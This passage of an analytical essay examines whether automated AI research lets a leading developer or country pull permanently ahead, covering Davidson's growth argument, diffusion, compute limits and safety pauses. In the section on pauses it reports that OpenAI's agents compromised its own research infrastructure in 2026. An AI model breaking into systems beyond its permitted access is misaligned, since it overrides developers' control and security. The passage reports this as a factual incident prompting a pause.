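For most of that period, though, f was close to zero. It has since risen to perhaps 0.4, which would remove most of that margin. If c has stayed the same, the Chinese gap should settle at a much higher level over the next few years. If the gap widened without a matching change in compute, that would be the clearest public sign that feedback was outweighing the forces that narrow the gap.

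### Davidson's argument about outgrowing the world

In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, worked through an extreme case of how large a lead could become if feedback did prove stronger. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow all the others put together, without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, a country can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output. Growth would then be hyperbolic, with p = 2 in Ord's equation, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. If one economy starts three times as large as another, the smaller grows by only 20% in the time the larger takes to double, so the ratio between them rises from three to five. When the larger has grown tenfold, it is 21 times as large as the smaller.

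Davidson first considers whether trade could prevent this, since countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all other countries traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the others on its own, a country needs more than half of the world's output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%.

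No AI developer is near that threshold. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the most compute of the five American developers that Epoch AI compared, but only 28% of their total. The comparison with trade is imperfect, however, because OpenAI's rivals don't combine their research. Together they are therefore weaker than a single developer with the same total compute would be.

No country is self-sufficient either. Making advanced chips requires machines and materials from all over the world, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. He thinks a country might accept that for a while, since an economy that doubles every year or faster would soon recover. Frontier developers depend on others much more than countries do. Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all their compute, partly from companies that compete with them, and neither could replace its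 suppliers by accepting a temporary loss of output.

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most persuasive reason to doubt that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, as Japan and later China did in the 20th century. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad. In his example, an American AI teaches German workers to build robots in existing German factories, which leaves the robots and much of the knowledge in Germany. He concludes that the leading country probably could still outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

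### Could a single company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson applies the argument to a single company. He thinks a company is unlikely to outgrow the world, but he calls the possibility "strikingly plausible". A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that help its rivals, because one management decides what to sell.

The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Davidson supposes that it is the first to automate AI research and makes a burst of progress. It then uses that temporary lead to gain a more durable one, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI compute, lobbying for rules that favour it, or sabotaging its rivals.

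The leading company would next have to turn its AI into physical production before another company caught up. The world's productive capital, such as factories and machines, is worth about $400 trillion. To exceed that total in nine months, a company starting with $1 trillion would have to double its capital about every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. Davidson expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matches people at all work. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later added that the company would have more advanced AI than he had assumed, which makes very fast doubling more plausible.

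Even in this scenario, faster research alone doesn't make the lead permanent. It gives the company several months to gain an advantage that rivals cannot copy. The obvious one is control of compute, but the leader would have to outbid everyone else for most of the supply, or persuade Nvidia, Google and the large cloud companies to stop serving its rivals.

### Whether copying can keep up with research

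Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that diffusion may not protect followers, because he expected research to speed up more than leaks. A spy still has to get a job at the company, and a researcher who changes employers still has to resign and move. If AI does the research but copying still depends on people, the leader's advantage should grow.

If followers can only copy the leader, the gap in points equals the leader's pace multiplied by the time copying takes. At 14 points a year and a three-month delay, the gap is 3.5 points. If research becomes ten times as fast and copying still takes three months, the gap grows to 35 points. If copying also becomes five times as fast, the delay falls to about 18 days and the gap is seven points. The gap stays at 3.5 points only if copying speeds up as much as research does.

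The best answer to Kokotajlo is that followers will have capable AI too. A company three months behind has roughly the AI that the leader had three months ago. It can use that AI to reproduce published methods, build training tasks and test guesses about how the leader's model works.

The follower still has to train its own model, but that delay doesn't necessarily favour the leader. If a training run takes three months whatever the researchers do, it delays the leader's next model too. The leader benefits from delays that affect only the follower, and the most important of these is the wait for the leader to release its model. Until then, the follower can't distil the model because it has no access to it, and it may not know what the model can do.

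So Kokotajlo's argument applies much more strongly to followers that depend on distillation than to companies that do their own research. OpenAI and Anthropic can match each other without copying, so slow spying doesn't hold either of them back. A developer such as MiniMax could have a serious problem if a leader stopped releasing its best models.

### What could slow the loop

Experiments need compute, and AI researchers would still have to wait for the chips to finish each training run. Suppose half the time a project takes is waiting for experiments. If AI makes all the other work ten times as fast, the project finishes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time at all, the project would finish only twice as fast. OpenAI's September report describes compute as one limit on progress that may become more important as others disappear.

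If compute is the main limit, faster research favours the developer with the most chips, which may not be the one with the best model. A better model could partly make up for a shortage of chips by choosing more useful experiments or finding ways to run them with less compute, so the technical leader's current model would still give it some advantage in building the next one.

Lorica reports that METR sees no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how much METR's view depends on the extra compute Anthropic has ordered.

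Even with enough compute, research may get harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose each doubling of capability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 50% more work. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months, and an unlimited number would fit into four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the one before, it takes 50% longer, and progress slows even though AI is making researchers more productive.

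Nobody knows whether AI's acceleration of AI research will compound or amount to a single large improvement in research speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. One year of faster progress can't establish that it will compound, because a single large improvement would also produce a faster year. To tell the two apart, we would need to see the pace keep rising as developers use up the improvements that current methods allow.

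Diminishing returns would tend to close leads. The leader reaches the hard problems first, while the follower is still making the easier improvements and can see how the leader made them.

If returns diminish slowly enough for growth to keep accelerating, the follower falls further behind in capability but no further behind in months, as in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth. The initial gap in time therefore matters a great deal. A company that automated research a year before anyone else would have time to buy up compute or strengthen its hold on customers. Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied on public models, so whichever automates research first may have only weeks before the other does the same.

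### Keeping the best model inside the company

A leader could try to lengthen that period by keeping its best model for its own researchers. This would prevent distillation and free compute for research, though probably only a modest amount. If Anthropic had stopped serving customers in the first half of 2026, it could have increased its spending on research compute by only about a quarter, and it would have lost the revenue that helps pay for the rest.

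A cheaper strategy is to sell older models and withhold the newest. The leader would do this only if it believed that faster research was worth more than the customers it would lose. That becomes more likely as f rises. If a few months of exclusive use doubled the speed of research, a company with enough money might well stop selling its best model.

Developers can also withhold details of how they use AI in research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Public evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research may therefore become scarcer as the effect grows.

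### What a pause costs the leader

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given up some speed for safety in 2026. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra further, after early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cybersecurity. Compute for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59% within a week.

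The total hardly changed, because researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of that fall. GPT-6 Astra also had the top public score in early autumn. A developer can evidently keep its position through a short pause on one model, especially if its staff can continue other research.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. If Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks, it would have lost about 1.6 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year, too little to identify with confidence on the index. The real loss should be smaller because smaller-scale research is continuing, although it could grow if the model's delay also holds up research it would have helped with.

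*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, 2026) modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This estimate doesn't cover whether Anthropic will fall behind OpenAI or Google, or by how much.

The effect on the date could be small because Anthropic's other research continues, in which case its position might hardly change. It could also be small because a rival will develop the same capabilities at almost the same time, in which case Anthropic could lose first place. To find out how the delay affects Anthropic's position, we would have to compare its next model with the models OpenAI and Google have by then, including those that only their own staff can use.
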